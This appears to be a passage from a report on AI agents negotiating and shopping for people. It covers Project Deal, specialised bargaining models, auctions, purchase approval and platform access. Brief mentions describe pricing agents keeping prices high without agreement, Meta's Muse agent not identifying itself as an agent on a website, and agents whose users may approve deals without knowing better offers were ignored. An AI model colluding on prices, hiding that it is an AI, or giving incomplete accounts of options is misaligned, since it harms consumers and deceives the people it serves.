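A model trained to negotiate can bargain better than a much larger general model. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent with 30 billion parameters, trained to negotiate with several buyers at once. It closed 82.8 per cent of its deals and never sold below cost. DeepSeek-V3.1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, closed 53.9 per cent. Large sellers may therefore use specialised bargaining agents against customers whose agents are general assistants.

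### What better rules could have changed

A formal mechanism could have made bargaining skill less important in Project Deal. Several people wanted the ruby, so the seller could have held a second-price auction. The buyers' agents would then have done best by bidding their users' true values, which Haiku could do almost as well as Opus. The seller's agent would only have had to choose a minimum price.

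An auction helps less when only one buyer wants the item. The buyer and seller then both have a reason to misstate their price limits, as in the piano sale.

Central matching might have found trades that the agents missed because they answered advertisements one at a time. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, central matching usually produced more stable results than free negotiation. But each user in that study needed one place, while the employees could buy and sell any number of items for money, so the same mechanisms would need changes to work for them.

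None of these rules would have prevented Project Deal's best-known mistake, in which an employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and the agents couldn't ask their users anything afterwards. Even in a strategy-proof auction, the agent would have bid its mistaken estimate of what the snowboard was worth to him.

Asking him before paying would have helped. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Muse needs separate approval for every purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a payment method. Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) reports that users in the United States can approve Dots' purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. But a user who sees only the final deal may approve a bad price without knowing that the agent ignored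 better offers.

Approval also leaves the agent to decide which options to present. Kireyev found that, given the same set of hotel choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. If users don't specify how much they would pay for a better hotel, the trade-off between price and quality depends largely on which model they use.

### How far the results reach

The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from an AI company who traded with colleagues they would meet again. All the agents ran on Anthropic's models, and nobody had a strong reason to cheat. These conditions probably made the market friendlier than one among strangers. In the survey, 46 per cent of respondents said they would pay for such a service. By contrast, most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money, according to Sataua's *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and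 check out* (2026).

Magentic Marketplace avoids the problem of unusual volunteers by using simulated customers. The researchers can calculate the best possible result exactly because they decided what every customer wanted, but real diners might accept a restaurant without live music if the food was cheap enough. Because the market has no memory, a restaurant can't lose its reputation by inventing an award or learn that fast replies win orders, so the experiment doesn't show whether the predicted race for speed would occur.

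### Will cheap bargaining improve markets?

The optimistic argument is that agents make bargaining inexpensive. A trade over a $12 lamp may not be worth half an hour of haggling for two people, but agents can haggle for very little money. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach efficient agreements regardless of who initially held the legal rights. Bansal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Rothschild and others that predicts dramatic changes once both sides of a market have agents. A customer's agent could ask dozens of businesses about options that their websites don't list, which few people would do by telephone.

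Agents could also help people who dislike haggling. Everyone in Project Deal's real run had the same model, and their bargaining instructions seem to have made little difference, so a shy seller could do about as well as a pushy one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could reduce the power of online platforms over their users.

Sceptics can reply that easy communication doesn't reveal private information, so some worthwhile sales can still fail, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows. Sellers' agents may also learn to keep prices high without any agreement, as the pricing agents did. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites early evidence that leaving agents to negotiate without a central mechanism is costly. It notes that no existing standard for agents determines who gets a resource when many agents want it. This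 is a reason to design markets carefully, and many optimists could accept it.

Existing platforms can also shut agents out. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent, publicly citing the agent's lack of transparency, according to Loosemore's *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?* (2026). Loosemore had a friend try Muse on a website for finding rubbish collection dates. Muse used the pages made for people and didn't identify itself as an agent, although the site also offered a connection for agents. Requiring agents to identify themselves would answer Amazon's stated objection but also make them easier to block or charge more.

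Both sides worry about unequal agents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* discusses two remedies that supporters have proposed. One is a basic agent service for everybody, which would narrow the gap if the basic agent was good enough. The other is a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. In Project Deal's mixed runs, such credentials would have ended the sales between Opus and Haiku, but also cut off each seller from about half of the possible buyers.
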